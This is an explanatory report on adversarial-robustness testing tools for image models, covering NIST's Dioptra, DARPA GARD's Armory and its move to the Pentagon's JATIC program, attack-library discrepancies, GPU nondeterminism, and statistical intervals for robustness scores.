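| Function task | A Python function that does one piece of work, such as training a model |
| Plugin | A collection of Python files that contain tasks |
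| Entrypoint | A reusable sequence of tasks with settings that the user can change |
| Experiment | A container for related entrypoints and their runs |
| Job | One run of an entrypoint with particular settings |
| Artifact | A result saved to disk, such as a trained model |
| Metric | A number recorded at a particular step of a job |
| Snapshot | A saved version of any of these resources at one point in time |

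### An adversarial experiment, step by step

NIST's *Workflow Architecture* outlines an experiment that tests attacks and defenses. It lists the tasks and their order but gives no accuracy scores. A user could follow this outline to test, for example, a CIFAR-10 classifier against PGD.

The user first writes the tasks as Python functions. NIST's outline has one function to prepare a dataset, one to train a model, one to evaluate it and one to generate adversarial examples. Separate artifact tasks save the trained model and the altered images to disk and load them again later. NIST's *Running Hello World* shows that one extra line turns an ordinary function into a Dioptra task. A function that calculates accuracy could look like this:

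```python
from dioptra import pyplugs

@pyplugs.register
def accuracy(predictions, labels):
    return float((predictions == labels).mean())
```

The user then registers the functions in a plugin and declares a type for each input and output, such as a number, a piece of text or a user-defined type. Dioptra checks that the types match when one task passes a result to another. This catches some mistakes, such as passing a dataset to a task that takes a model. It would not catch a perturbation budget on the wrong scale if the user declared the budget as a number, because 8 and 0.031 are both numbers.

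Next, the user arranges the tasks into entrypoints. NIST's outline includes the first two entrypoints in this table. A user who wants a score also needs one like the third.

| Entrypoint | Sequence of tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model | Prepare dataset → train model → save model | A trained classifier |
| Create adversarial data | Load dataset → optimize attack → generate images → save images | A set of altered images |
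| Score the model | Load model and images → predict labels → calculate accuracy | Benign performance and accuracy under attack |

The user writes each sequence in YAML, a text format for structured settings. A task can pass its results to later tasks but not back to earlier ones, so the sequence cannot contain a loop, and the user has to put all of PGD's steps inside one Python function. That function could record the loss after every update as a metric. If the loss hardly rises, the attack may have failed because the defense is obstructing its gradients.

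To run the attack, the user creates an experiment, attaches the entrypoints and starts a job. When starting the job, the user sets the budget, step size and number of steps, and selects the saved model to attack. The API queues the job for a PyTorch worker, which runs the tasks in order and saves the altered images. To try a longer attack, the user starts another job with more steps, without changing the code. A series of jobs with different budgets would produce the kind of curve that Dong and colleagues recommended in place of a single score.

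Saving the altered images makes it easy to repeat DeepSec's most serious mistake. A user could generate one set of images from the undefended model and then score 13 defended models on it. That would take only one attack job, but a white-box test requires running the attack against each defended model to generate 13 separate sets of images. Dioptra will run either version and record which one the user chose.

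### Repeating someone else's experiment

Dioptra automatically takes snapshots of the resources used in each experiment. Suppose a researcher runs a PGD test in January, fixes a bug in the attack in March, and reruns the test in April. The January job stays linked to the old code and the April job to the new code, so a colleague can see why the two scores differ. If the code were just in a folder of scripts, the fix might have overwritten the version that produced the first result.

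A colleague who uses the same Dioptra installation can look up an attack job, find its entrypoint, settings and input files, and run it again. If the job used a saved model, the colleague can load the same snapshot rather than retrain the model, which is useful because a retrained model may have slightly different weaknesses.

Repeating the test elsewhere takes more work. The second person has to install Dioptra, obtain the plugins and entrypoints, add the dataset and set up a worker with the right software. If the original user built a custom worker, the second person needs that too. NIST's *Dioptra 1.1.0 documentation* includes guides to importing resources, adding datasets and distributing plugins. Even with all of this and a complete record of the original test, the score may still differ.

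The record also depends on what the user registers. For example, if a function downloads a model from an outside website, a snapshot of the function preserves the download instruction but not necessarily the model, which the website's owner may later change. It is safer to save the model as an artifact and load that version in later jobs.

People who share a Dioptra installation can see and reuse one another's work, which helps a research team but could be a problem for an organization that tests confidential models. Users have their own accounts, but Dioptra has only one group, called "public". NIST's 2024 record listed access controls as "coming soon", and 19 months later the project page for version 1.1.0 still did. An agency testing models from two competing companies would probably need a separate installation for each.

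### Dioptra and GARD-Armory compared

Both testbeds use Docker containers and can run attacks on machine-learning models. They differ mainly in how much of the test their developers have already designed.

| | GARD-Armory | Dioptra |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Testing defenses against deliberate attacks | Running and recording any experiment written in Python |
| Datasets | Supplied with the scenarios | Added by the user |
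| Threat model | Part of each scenario | Chosen by the user |
| Attacks | Mostly from ART | Written or imported by the user |
| Metrics | Built in, with the option of adding others | Calculated by the user's tasks |
| Instructions for a run | One JSON configuration file | YAML entrypoints, plus settings for each job |
| Starting a run | Usually from the command line | From a website, a Python client or other software |
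| Record of a run | A results file in an output folder | A searchable history with snapshots of the resources |
| License | MIT | Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 |

A user who accepts the choices built into Armory can test a model with little new code. Results are easier to compare because everyone who runs the same scenario starts with the same task, data and threat model. But a user whose problem doesn't match any scenario has to change one or write a new one.

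Dioptra suits a wider range of problems and requires more decisions from its users. Suppose two companies test the same classifier. One uses FGSM at a budget of 2/255 and reports 80% accuracy under attack. The other runs 100 steps of PGD at 8/255 and reports 30%. Dioptra could store a full record of both tests and let others repeat them, but it could not determine which threat was more realistic. Someone who saw only the two percentages might conclude that the companies had tested different models.

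Users also choose how to summarize the results. A user who wanted GARD's DFOM would have to write a task to calculate it. A user could also average the scores from many attacks, as DeepSec did, but the averages would be a poor estimate of the risk even though they would be easy to reproduce.

According to Nextgov, NIST recommends that before users start, they state their assumptions about the threat and how they will use the model, then work out which attacks are relevant and choose metrics that fit the most important risks. NIST also wants them to ask whether the product needs machine learning at all. Harold Booth, the NIST computer scientist who presented Dioptra in 2022, stressed that people should understand how the available measurements relate to their own systems.

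A researcher can combine the two approaches. Dioptra can import existing Python packages, so a user could turn ART's attacks into Dioptra tasks instead of writing PGD from scratch. Armory's successor, armory-library, has also moved closer to Dioptra. In Two Six Labs' tutorial *Getting Started*, the user normally supplies the model and dataset, and the attack comes from armory-library or ART. A Dioptra task could in principle also call armory-library to run the attack, while Dioptra records the job.

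### Intended uses and actual users

NIST expects developers to use Dioptra to test their own models while building them, buyers to assess models "during acquisition", and auditors to test models for compliance. NIST also proposes using the software for research, public challenges and red-teaming, in which a team acts as an attacker.

When NIST released version 1.0.0, it suggested that government agencies and smaller companies could use Dioptra to check developers' claims about their systems, according to ADMIN Magazine's *NIST Releases Open Source Tool for Assessing Risk of AI Models*. For a white-box test, the developer would have to share the model. The agency or company would also have to decide in advance what score was acceptable, because Dioptra has no general passing score.

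The same announcement linked Dioptra to the risks of generative AI, but NIST built it to test image classifiers. SC Media reported that users could adapt it for other purposes, such as speech recognition. NIST's explanation of the project still uses predictive models, which assign labels or scores to inputs, as its main example. Dioptra's general design would let a user test a chatbot if someone wrote the attacks and a way to score the answers. The need for such tests has grown. On November 9, NIST (2026) announced a draft of its attack taxonomy that concentrates on AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software.

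There is much less evidence of Dioptra's actual use than of its intended uses. A NIST spokesperson told SC Media in 2024 that user feedback had helped shape Dioptra, which suggests that people outside the development team had tried it. The spokesperson did not name them or describe what they had tested. NIST's project page lists types of user but does not name an agency or company. The 2024 release received news coverage, but the coverage does not show that anyone relied on Dioptra to approve or reject a model.

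The Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory have developed their own testbed, Mjölnir, for utilities, grid operators and others in the energy sector, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. Users upload models and attack them to see how easily someone could manipulate them or extract information. The department wants the results to show which model is most robust and by how much. Mjölnir's aims are similar to Dioptra's, but FedScoop does not mention Dioptra, so the article gives no evidence that Mjölnir uses it.

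NIST itself uses a different arrangement to compare models or defenses under identical conditions. NIST's *System Architecture* describes a shared testbed for programs that look for trojans, or backdoors, in trained models. Developers submit their detectors in containers, and NIST runs them on data it keeps secret. Each official evaluation is limited to 36 hours. A smaller test server lets developers check that their software works before they submit it officially.

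In July 2026, NIST started a similar program for large models that process both images and text. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, the first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety. Outside organizations can contribute datasets or submit models, and NIST scores all models with the same metrics. It withholds the test data so developers cannot train their models on it. With Dioptra, whoever runs the test controls the data, so a company testing its own product can choose the test images.

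## Whether a robustness test gives the same answer twice

An Armory configuration file or a Dioptra snapshot saves the instructions for a test so that someone can run it again. Whether the second run gives the same result depends on what has changed. A tester might rerun the same code on the same machine, have another laboratory run it, use another library's version of the same attack, or try a different attack to see whether the models still rank in the same order.

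| What changes | Why the answer may differ | What containers, fixed configurations and snapshots can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Random choices, and the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers | Repeat the random choices and use deterministic settings, if the user specifies both |
| The laboratory | Different hardware, missing files, newer software | Supply the same software and settings, but not the same hardware |
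| The library that supplies the attack | Different default settings, loss functions and bugs | Preserve the version used, but not show whether it is a good one |
| The attack | A defense may stop one attack and not another | Make it easier to run several attacks, but not choose them |

### Running the same code again

Many attacks use random numbers. PGD, for instance, may start from a random point within the perturbation budget. A random-number generator produces the same sequence each time it starts from the same number, called a seed. The tester may have to set seeds separately in Python, PyTorch and the numerical library NumPy, because each has its own generator.

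Even with fixed seeds, a graphics processor (GPU) can give slightly different results from one run to the next. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when calculated from left to right, because rounding removes the 1, but it gives 1 if the computer does the subtraction first. A GPU splits a long sum among many tasks that run at once, and some programs add the pieces in whatever order the tasks finish.

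These rounding differences are usually tiny, but PGD can magnify them because it uses only the sign of each gradient value. If a pixel's gradient is almost zero, a rounding difference can flip its sign and move the pixel the opposite way. With a step size of 2/255, two runs could differ by 4/255 at that pixel after one step, which is half the common CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255.

PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) describes a setting that replaces nondeterministic operations with deterministic ones, which are often slower, and stops the program if no replacement exists. Without this setting, an attack that uses gradients may vary more between runs than an ordinary prediction. PyTorch lists four methods for computing attention, a step in transformer models. All four are deterministic when making predictions, but three are nondeterministic by default when computing gradients. A tester could therefore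 get the same benign performance in every run but slightly different accuracy under attack.

*Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) warns that such variation can prevent certification of commercial software. The variation may have little effect on average robustness scores. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, studied graph neural networks, which classify items partly by the links between them. They trained 100 models, tested each on 500 items and ran the nondeterministic version 10,000 times. At every attack strength in their main table, the average number of correct answers was the same with deterministic and nondeterministic settings.

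The researchers could also make the variation worse on purpose. They ran a second program on the same GPU to multiply large matrices, and adjusted the matrix size until the extra load reliably changed some of the model's answers. Under one attack, the average number of correct answers out of 500 fell from 316 to 303. The paper gives this drop as 4.6%, but it is 2.6 percentage points, or 4.1% of 316.

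The experiments covered only graph networks and a simple linear classifier, and their graph library uses nondeterministic sums by default. GPU rounding probably has little effect on an image classifier's average score. It matters more when a tester needs to confirm that a particular image fools a particular model, especially on a shared server.

### Moving the test to another laboratory

A container gives a second laboratory the same libraries, but it runs on whatever GPU the laboratory owns. PyTorch does not guarantee identical results on different platforms, even with the same seeds. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), deterministic settings do not prevent differences between types of GPU. Models trained on two types can have similar accuracy and still give very different answers to individual inputs. This is a particular problem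 for poisoning tests, which train a new model each time, while in an evasion test the second laboratory can load the original model.

Armory keeps the configuration files from GARD's earlier evaluation rounds in separate folders, so another laboratory can look up the settings. But the container specified in each file does not hold all the code. Users can edit code in their working folder without changing the container. Some baseline models and experimental ART attacks also need code that Armory downloads from other GitHub repositories when the test starts. Specifying a fixed version is optional. If a repository's owner changes or deletes the code, the same configuration may run different code or fail, as one GARD submission did in 2021 when a folder was missing.

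A model's name does not identify it precisely enough either. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) tried an older attack called TOG on two builds of the YOLOv3 object detector. mAP fell from 0.79 to 0.02 on TOG's own build, but only from 0.76 to 0.59 on the build from MMDetection, a popular collection of detectors. They interpret this as the attack failing to transfer. A laboratory that received the altered images and tested them only on the MMDetection build would conclude that YOLOv3 was fairly robust.

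Image size can affect the result just as much. A newer attack, AFOG, resizes each image before altering it. The altered images reduced the mAP of a detector called DETR to 0.13, but mAP was 0.67 when Winter and colleagues returned the images to their original size.

Physical tests are harder still to repeat, since nobody can photograph the same street twice under identical conditions. DARPA said APRICOT's photographs of printed patches were meant to make research reproducible, because every laboratory can use the same pictures. Simulators also let researchers change the attack while keeping the scene the same. *PADetBench* (2024) compares 20 physical attacks on 48 detectors in CARLA, the driving simulator that GARD used, with the same weather, distances and camera angles for each attack.

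All of this evidence is indirect. A direct test would have two laboratories run the same GARD configuration and compare their results image by image.

### One attack, several implementations

Most of GARD's scores depend on how ART's developers wrote the attacks. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, taken from six libraries, including ART, and from the attacks' inventors. It tested all of them on five CIFAR-10 models and a selection on four ImageNet models. The paper reports 815 experiments in total, but the runs it lists add up to 650.

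AttackBench let each attack query the model at most 2,000 times per image, counting both predictions and gradient calculations. A limit on the number of steps would have been less fair, because some attacks do more work in each step. Once an attack reached the limit, AttackBench gave it correct predictions and zero gradients so that it could make no more progress. AttackBench also saved the smallest successful change each attack found, because many attacks return their last attempt even if an earlier one was better.

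To score an attack, Cinà and colleagues plotted the model's accuracy against the perturbation budget. A stronger attack lowers accuracy sooner and leaves a smaller area under the curve. They also made a reference curve by taking the best result for each image from all the attacks. The score, which they call optimality, is:

optimality = (ρ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ · ε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is the model's benign accuracy, and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the combined attacks reduce accuracy to zero. A is the area under the curve for the attack being scored, and A* is the area for the combined attacks. If ρ is 0.9 and ε₀ is 0.10, then ρ · ε₀ is 0.09. An attack with an area of 0.05, compared with 0.03 for the combined attacks, scores (0.09 − 0.05)/(0.09 − 0.03), or 67%. A score of 100% would mean the attack matched the best known result on every image, though a better attack might still exist.

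The largest differences involved APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The ℓ1 norm in the table is the sum of the changes to all pixel values. AdvLib is another library of attacks.

| Dataset and norm | Higher optimality | Lower optimality |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | Original code, 90.9% | ART, 26% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | Original code, 97.5% | ART, 77.5% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | AdvLib, 95.9% | Original code, 36.2% |
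| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | AdvLib, 97% | Original code, 39.1% |

Cinà and colleagues traced ART's low score to a default setting. ART starts APGD from five random points, while the original code starts from one. Extra starts normally make an attack stronger, but here they used up the queries before ART's version had tried smaller budgets. A tester who ran it at one fixed budget with plenty of computing time might see little of this loss.

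The ℓ1 row may also exaggerate the gap, because the two programs may not use quite the same algorithm. The paper's tables list the 90.9% under a variant of APGD designed for that norm and ART's 26% under ordinary APGD. With no limit on the size of the change, ART's attack fooled the models on 98.8% of images. It scored 26% because it made larger changes than necessary, not because it usually failed.

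The original code is not always a reliable standard. On ImageNet it did much worse than AdvLib's version, which used a different loss function by default. The researchers also found bugs in several programs. One attack's original code crashed unless every image fooled the model at the start.

In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) repeat the ART result and warn against using library attacks without checking them. Much of the team is the same, so this is not independent confirmation. AttackBench's results show that two careful testers can both report "APGD, default settings" and get very different scores. A container would not prevent this, because it would reproduce the weaker version of the attack as faithfully as the stronger one. The results do not show that Armory's published scores are wrong, and AttackBench left out the patch attacks that GARD relied on.

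### When another attack changes the ranking

A buyer choosing between two models may care less about their exact scores than about which is more robust. Dong and colleagues found that which of two defenses was more robust could depend on the perturbation budget, and Winter and colleagues later found that it can also depend on the attack. They trained copies of YOLOv3 on images altered by different attacks, then tested each copy against every attack. EBAD makes a detector mislabel objects, OSFD distorts the features it relies on, and Phantom Sponges makes it detect objects that are not there. The table gives mAP.

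| Training images | No attack | EBAD, strongest setting | OSFD | Phantom Sponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD, strongest setting | 0.687 | 0.660 | 0.494 | 0.647 |
| OSFD | 0.735 | 0.535 | 0.691 | 0.654 |
| Phantom Sponges | 0.741 | 0.362 | 0.273 | 0.730 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 0.730 | 0.648 | 0.689 | 0.674 |

Against each attack, the detector trained on that attack does best. A tester who ran only Phantom Sponges would therefore choose the detector that does worst against the other two attacks. The detector trained on a mixture comes second in all three tests and is probably the safest choice, but a tester would have to run several attacks to know that.

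Matching the strength of different attacks is also difficult. In EBAD, the budget ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, while in an attack called CAA it limits the change at each step. OSFD, with ε set to 5, changed pixel values by as much as 7. Attacks configured with the same ε can therefore change images by different amounts, so testers should measure the change in the finished images.

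A stable ranking can also be misleading. In another of their comparisons, a recent detector called DINO lost a smaller share of its mAP than any of the other six detectors under all eight attack settings. But the researchers had generated every attack on other detectors, so DINO faced only transfer attacks. Its lead might disappear against an attack designed for it.

### How much 20 images can show

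Even a test that repeats exactly would probably give a different score on another sample of images. If an attack succeeds on a share p of n independent images, the 95% Wilson interval gives a reasonable range for its true success rate:

[ p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For an attack that succeeds half the time, the intervals are:

| Test images | 95% interval for the success rate |
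|---|---|
| 20 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.47 to 0.53 |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes roughly four times as many images, and the images have to be independent. PADetBench uses 7,200 images for each attack, but they come from combinations of three objects, three locations and a fixed set of weather conditions and camera positions. Many show nearly the same thing, so they give a less precise estimate than 7,200 independent images would.

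Comparing two overlapping intervals is a poor way to judge a defense when both tests used the same images. In Armory's DAPRICOT scenario, the Robust DPatch attack succeeded on 56 of 100 images without JPEG compression and 61 with it. If compression changed the outcome on only five images, all for the worse, there would be about a one in 16 chance of a split that one-sided if compression had no real effect. If it changed 35 images, 20 for the worse and 15 for the better, the difference would be very weak evidence that compression mattered. Both cases produce the same two percentages, so a tester needs the result for each image.

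The Wilson formula does not work for mAP because mAP is not a count of successes. The software calculates mAP by ranking a detector's reported boxes by confidence across the whole test set and averaging the results over the classes. A bootstrap can estimate the uncertainty instead. With 20 test images, the tester draws 20 at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The tester recalculates mAP and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives an interval.

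DFOM is the share of lost accuracy that a defense recovers. Each bootstrap draw for it should use the same images for the undefended, attacked and defended scores. For video, the tester should draw whole clips, because neighboring frames are similar. With only 20 items, even the bootstrap interval is rough. The interval also reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of images, so a weak attack can produce a narrow interval around a score that is much too high.

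Armory's results for its two-sensor detector show how far a score can move. On 31 development images of street scenes, the Adversarial Patch attack reduced mAP from 0.87 to 0.66, and the defended model scored 0.76 under attack. That gives:

DFOM, development images = (0.76 − 0.66) / (0.87 − 0.66) ≈ 0.48

On the 20 test images, DFOM was only 0.18. DARPA's first-phase goal was 0.3, so the defense would pass on one set and fail on the other. The attack settings were the same, but the scenes differ and the developers used slightly different versions of Armory, so chance may not be the only cause. The tables give the number of images but no intervals or repeated runs, so readers cannot tell these explanations apart.

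### The empty cells in Armory's tables

Armory's developers reported no scores for the color-only street detector or the multi-object tracker when defended against Adversarial Patch, because the attack needs gradients that their JPEG defense did not supply.

The street detector's missing score could have been very good or very bad. On the street test images, the undefended detector scored 0.79 without an attack and 0.38 under Adversarial Patch. The detector with JPEG compression scored 0.74 without an attack. If compression had blocked the patch completely, DFOM would have been (0.74 − 0.38)/(0.79 − 0.38), or 0.88. If the defended detector had scored 0 under attack, DFOM would have been −0.93.

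The gap also affects how the defense looks overall, because Adversarial Patch was the stronger of the two attacks. Averaging the available scores would mean comparing an undefended detector that faced both attacks with a defended detector that faced only the weaker one.

The developers could have filled the cell with an adaptive attack that approximates the gradient of the JPEG compression. They could also have replayed images made against the undefended detector, but a reader might have mistaken that transfer result for a white-box one. An empty cell with an explanation is more useful than a number that could be misread that way. The two-sensor detector also has no defended score on the overhead test scenes, and that gap is unexplained, since the note about JPEG compression covers only the color-only detector.

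### What a tester should record

Someone who wants to repeat a test needs enough detail to run it, and someone who wants to use the result needs to know what it measured. A complete record would include:

| Part of the test | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | The file of trained weights and its checksum, the image size, the range of pixel values and any other preprocessing |
| Data | The exact test items, their labels and how the tester selected them |
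| Threat model | The attacker's goal and knowledge, and every limit on what the attacker can change |
| Attack | The library and version, all settings including defaults, the loss function, the number of restarts and queries, and whether the attack ran against the defended model |
| Defense | Its code and settings, and any approximation used for its gradient |
| Computer | The exact container, the version of any code downloaded separately, the type of GPU, the seeds and the deterministic settings |
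| Results | The prediction for each item before and after the attack, the measured size of each change, the number of repeated runs and an interval for each score |
| Failures | Crashes, unfinished runs and missing results, with the reasons |

Small entries can change the threat model. In Armory's two-sensor tests on overhead scenes, the attacker could change depth readings by 3 meters in the development set but only 0.03 meters in the test set, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

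AttackBench keeps part of this record automatically. For each image, it stores the number of queries, the running time, the size of the attacker's change and a hash, a short code that changes if even one pixel value changes. Another laboratory can use the hashes to check that it has the same images, even if the images' license does not allow the first laboratory to send copies. If the laboratories get different scores, they can find the images on which their results differ and rerun the attack on those.

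## The transfer of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's AI office, 2023–2026

Before GARD ended, its testing software gained a second sponsor, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon formed in 2022 to speed up its adoption of AI. In March 2024, Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, said that DARPA had given the CDAO some of the program's "tools and capabilities". DARPA works on early research and needs others to put the results into use. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, Turek thought the CDAO could spread the tools across the department, where users could adapt them to military needs.

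### Which tools moved, and who paid

Turek did not name the tools, but CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a slide presentation from 2024, lists 11 tools that belonged to the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). JATIC is the office's program for supplying model-testing software to the military. The descriptions of two of the tools, ART and Armory, mention adversarial attacks. The slides credit ART to IBM and Armory to Two Six Technologies. Only Armory began inside GARD.

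The list includes none of the defenses that GARD's research teams built, such as the one from Intel and Georgia Tech. Turek had spoken of "state-of-the-art defenses", and the CDAO may have received some of them privately. Public documents confirm only the transfer of software for testing models.

Acknowledgments in the software show who paid for it. Two Six replaced Armory with a Python library called armory-library, whose developers credit HR001120C0114, the DARPA contract that also funded the original Armory, and W519TC2392035, an Army contract for JATIC, according to Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library*. IBM made a new library from ART, the Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (HEART). Its package page on Libraries.io, *heart-library*, credits the CDAO and contract W519TC-23-9-2037. Apart from the hyphens, the two JATIC contract numbers differ only in the last digit, so the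 same Army contracting office probably issued both in fiscal 2023. Two Six published the first version of armory-library on August 2, 2023, seven months before Turek spoke.

The intended users were the military's own testers. The CDAO offered access to JATIC's server to anyone with an email address from the military, another government agency or a research center that works mainly for the government. The office wanted testers with no expertise in machine learning to be able to get 80 to 90% of the way to a good test. Armory-library and HEART are also publicly available for anyone to install.

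### JATIC and the Pentagon's scattered testing

Before JATIC, Pentagon programs often built their own AI testing tools, with little assurance that one program's software would work with another's, according to *CDAO JATIC* by Kitware, a software company that supplies two of JATIC's tools. A survey that the CDAO cites found that programs were spending money on local testing but still wanted department-wide support. The office also thought that military testers lacked experience with AI and that existing tools did not reproduce realistic operating conditions.

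JATIC's purpose was to make existing research software reliable and simple enough for military programs. GARD was one of several sources of that software. Kitware's toolkit for showing which parts of an image influenced a model came from another DARPA program, Explainable AI. Kitware's Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), which simulates how real sensors affect an image, grew out of work with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Other JATIC tools look for mislabeled data or turn test results into PowerPoint reports.

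The CDAO divides AI testing into four kinds: tests of a model by itself, of the model as part of a larger system, of how people work with that system, and of how the whole performs on representative missions. JATIC covers only the first. The CDAO reasoned that the same model-testing tools could serve many missions, while the other kinds of test require knowledge of a particular mission.

The CDAO's scheme puts realistic adversaries in the mission tests. A JATIC tool can measure how often a patch makes a detector miss a truck in a set of images, but not whether the crew would have seen the truck anyway or whether an enemy could get the patch into position.

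JATIC also started with only two tasks, image classification and object detection. GARD's evaluations had covered speech recognition, video, tracking and pairs of sensors as well, so JATIC's first plans left out much of what GARD's testbed could do.

### MAITE, the shared interface

A tester might want to run one company's detector on another company's images, using separate tools to blur the images and score the results. Each tool may require data in a different format, so someone has to write code to convert between them. JATIC addresses this with a set of shared Python interfaces called Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering (MAITE), which defines five types of component for each task.

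| Component | What it has to do |
|---|---|
| Dataset | Return any single item with its correct answer and a description |
| DataLoader | Deliver the items in batches |
| Augmentation | Take a batch, alter it and return it |
| Model | Take a batch of inputs and return predictions |
| Metric | Compare the predictions with the correct answers |

A model counts as a MAITE model if it has the required functions, with the right input and output types, even if its developer didn't build it from MAITE's own code. Before a test, a program called a static type checker can read the code and report any mismatch. NRTK's *JATIC Interoperability* describes adapters that turn the toolkit's sensor effects into MAITE augmentations, so a tester can apply them to images from any MAITE dataset.

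The type checker cannot confirm that two tools interpret the same numbers in the same way. Suppose a detector outputs a box as (10, 20, 50, 60), meaning that its corners are at (10, 20) and (50, 60). If the metric treats the last two numbers as width and height, the box becomes almost twice as large. A perfect detection would then appear to overlap the true box by only 53%, and the detector's mAP could fall without any attack. MAITE's documentation states what each value should mean, but each tool's developers have to follow it.

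MAITE's model interface also requires only predictions, not the gradients that many attacks need. For a white-box test, the tester still has to add a wrapper that supplies gradients, such as ART's.

Reproducibility is one of MAITE's stated aims, but its developers acknowledge that they have no standard for assembling a complete test and no central way of recording one. NIST designed Dioptra to assemble and record complete tests.

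Changes to a shared interface also create work for everyone who uses it. MIT developed MAITE under the name jatic-toolbox, released the first version in May 2023 and renamed it that December. According to MAITE's *Changelog*, version 0.5.0 of March 2024 was incompatible with earlier versions. The developers changed the interfaces in response to users' experience and temporarily removed a feature for loading outside models and datasets. The release notes in Safety's *Heart-library* show that IBM had to rework HEART's core code, example notebooks and application to match. MAITE's next major release changed the format of batches, and IBM updated HEART again.

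By December 2025, MAITE had reached version 0.9.2, but its *protocols (by AI problem)* still listed interfaces for only two tasks, image classification and object detection.

### How Armory became a library

Two Six began the JATIC version in 2023 with an exact copy of the original Armory, expecting the two to "diverge radically". Two Six Labs' *Armory open-source strategy* proposed to JATIC's leaders that development move to GitHub as armory-library, where anyone could follow it from day to day. Until then, the developers had kept the new code on a closed server because the CDAO had not decided how to handle open-source software. They had also published it on PyPI, under the temporary name "charmory", to make installation easier for other JATIC teams.

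The public could report faults and propose changes on GitHub, but only Two Six staff could accept the changes. JATIC's server would copy the code from there automatically, while the program's internal plans and notes stayed on the server, unpublished.

Users of armory-library call its functions from their own Python code instead of writing a configuration file. The library uses PyTorch for models and ART for attacks, and it can load datasets from public collections such as Hugging Face. It also sends all settings and scores to MLflow, a program that logs machine-learning experiments.

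In a full evaluation, the library scores the model first on unaltered data, then on attacked data, and then on attacked data with a defense in place. These three scores are the N, P and M in GARD's Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM), so a user can calculate DFOM from one evaluation, as long as the attack in the last stage targets the defended model.

Faults in ART can also carry over to armory-library. According to a dependency list that Ecosyste.ms appears to have compiled in April 2024, armory-library requires ART 1.15.1, the last version before a fix for object-detection wrappers that altered the original images. Two Six may have switched to a later version in its June 2024 releases, but anyone relying on older object-detection results should check which ART version produced them.

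### What the military gained and lost with the fixed scenarios

A library better suits an organization that wants to test its own models. Armory's scenarios came with civilian datasets, but with armory-library a military tester can supply images from the aircraft or satellite that will use the model. The library also runs wherever Python and PyTorch do, without Docker.

A library is also easier to automate. The CDAO expects programs to retrain their models often and wants each new version tested within the platform where engineers build it. A few function calls are easier to add to that process than a separate testbed. The office also warns programs that their initial metrics will turn out to be the wrong ones, and a user can replace a metric in a library without redesigning a whole scenario.

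The main loss is that results are harder to compare. Everyone who ran a GARD scenario used the same data and the same limits on the attack. Two offices using the library would each choose their own data and limits, and those choices can change the result a great deal. In GARD's xView tests, enlarging the Masked PGD patch from 50 to 75 pixels on a side halved the detector's mAP.

Without the container, users also have to record their software versions themselves. MLflow saves the settings of a test, but another laboratory still needs the same releases of PyTorch, ART and the other libraries to repeat it.

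Armory-library lacks some kinds of test that the old testbed had. Its developers describe it as specializing in evasion attacks and say they plan to add poisoning attacks later. A military office worried that someone might tamper with its training data would have to go back to the old testbed or write its own test.

### HEART, IBM's selection from ART

ART's wide range of attacks is useful to researchers but confusing for a tester who has never attacked a model. IBM therefore chose a smaller set for defense users and added guides and worked examples. HEART organizes its attacks by whether someone could carry them out in the physical world, how they change the input, and whether they need white-box or black-box access. People who don't want to write much code can use a web application.

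The library has three main modules. One contains the attacks, another contains "estimators" that wrap the model so the attacks can use it, and the last calculates scores. HEART follows MAITE's interfaces, so its users can combine it with other JATIC tools.

Each attack matters more when there are fewer to choose from. Version 0.4.0 of HEART added support for the Faster R-CNN object detector and a patch attack to demonstrate on it. According to the release notes, the attack's code comes from ART's Robust DPatch, which was much weaker than the alternatives in GARD's own tests. A tester who relied on Robust DPatch alone would probably overestimate a detector's robustness.

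### A HEART evaluation, step by step

HEART's *Evaluation Metrics* explains the order of steps in a test but gives no sample results, so the numbers in this example are invented. A tester has an image classifier, Model A, and 200 labeled images.

1. The tester wraps the model in a HEART estimator, so that the attack can get predictions and, for a white-box test, gradients.
2. The model labels the original images. It gets 180 right, so its clean accuracy is 90%.
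3. The tester chooses an attack, such as PGD, sets its budget and runs it on the images.
4. The model labels the altered images, and HEART scores the answers in two ways.

Robust accuracy is calculated over all the images, while adversarial accuracy is calculated over only those that the model labeled correctly before the attack. The table adds Model B, a second, less accurate classifier that the tester attacks in the same way.

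| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 180 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 50% |
| Correct both before and after | 54 | 50 |
| Wrong before, correct after | 2 | 0 |
| Robust accuracy | 56/200 = 28% | 50/200 = 25% |
| Adversarial accuracy | 54/180 = 30% | 50/100 = 50% |
| Clean minus robust accuracy | 62 points | 25 points |
| Clean minus adversarial accuracy | 60 points | 0 points |

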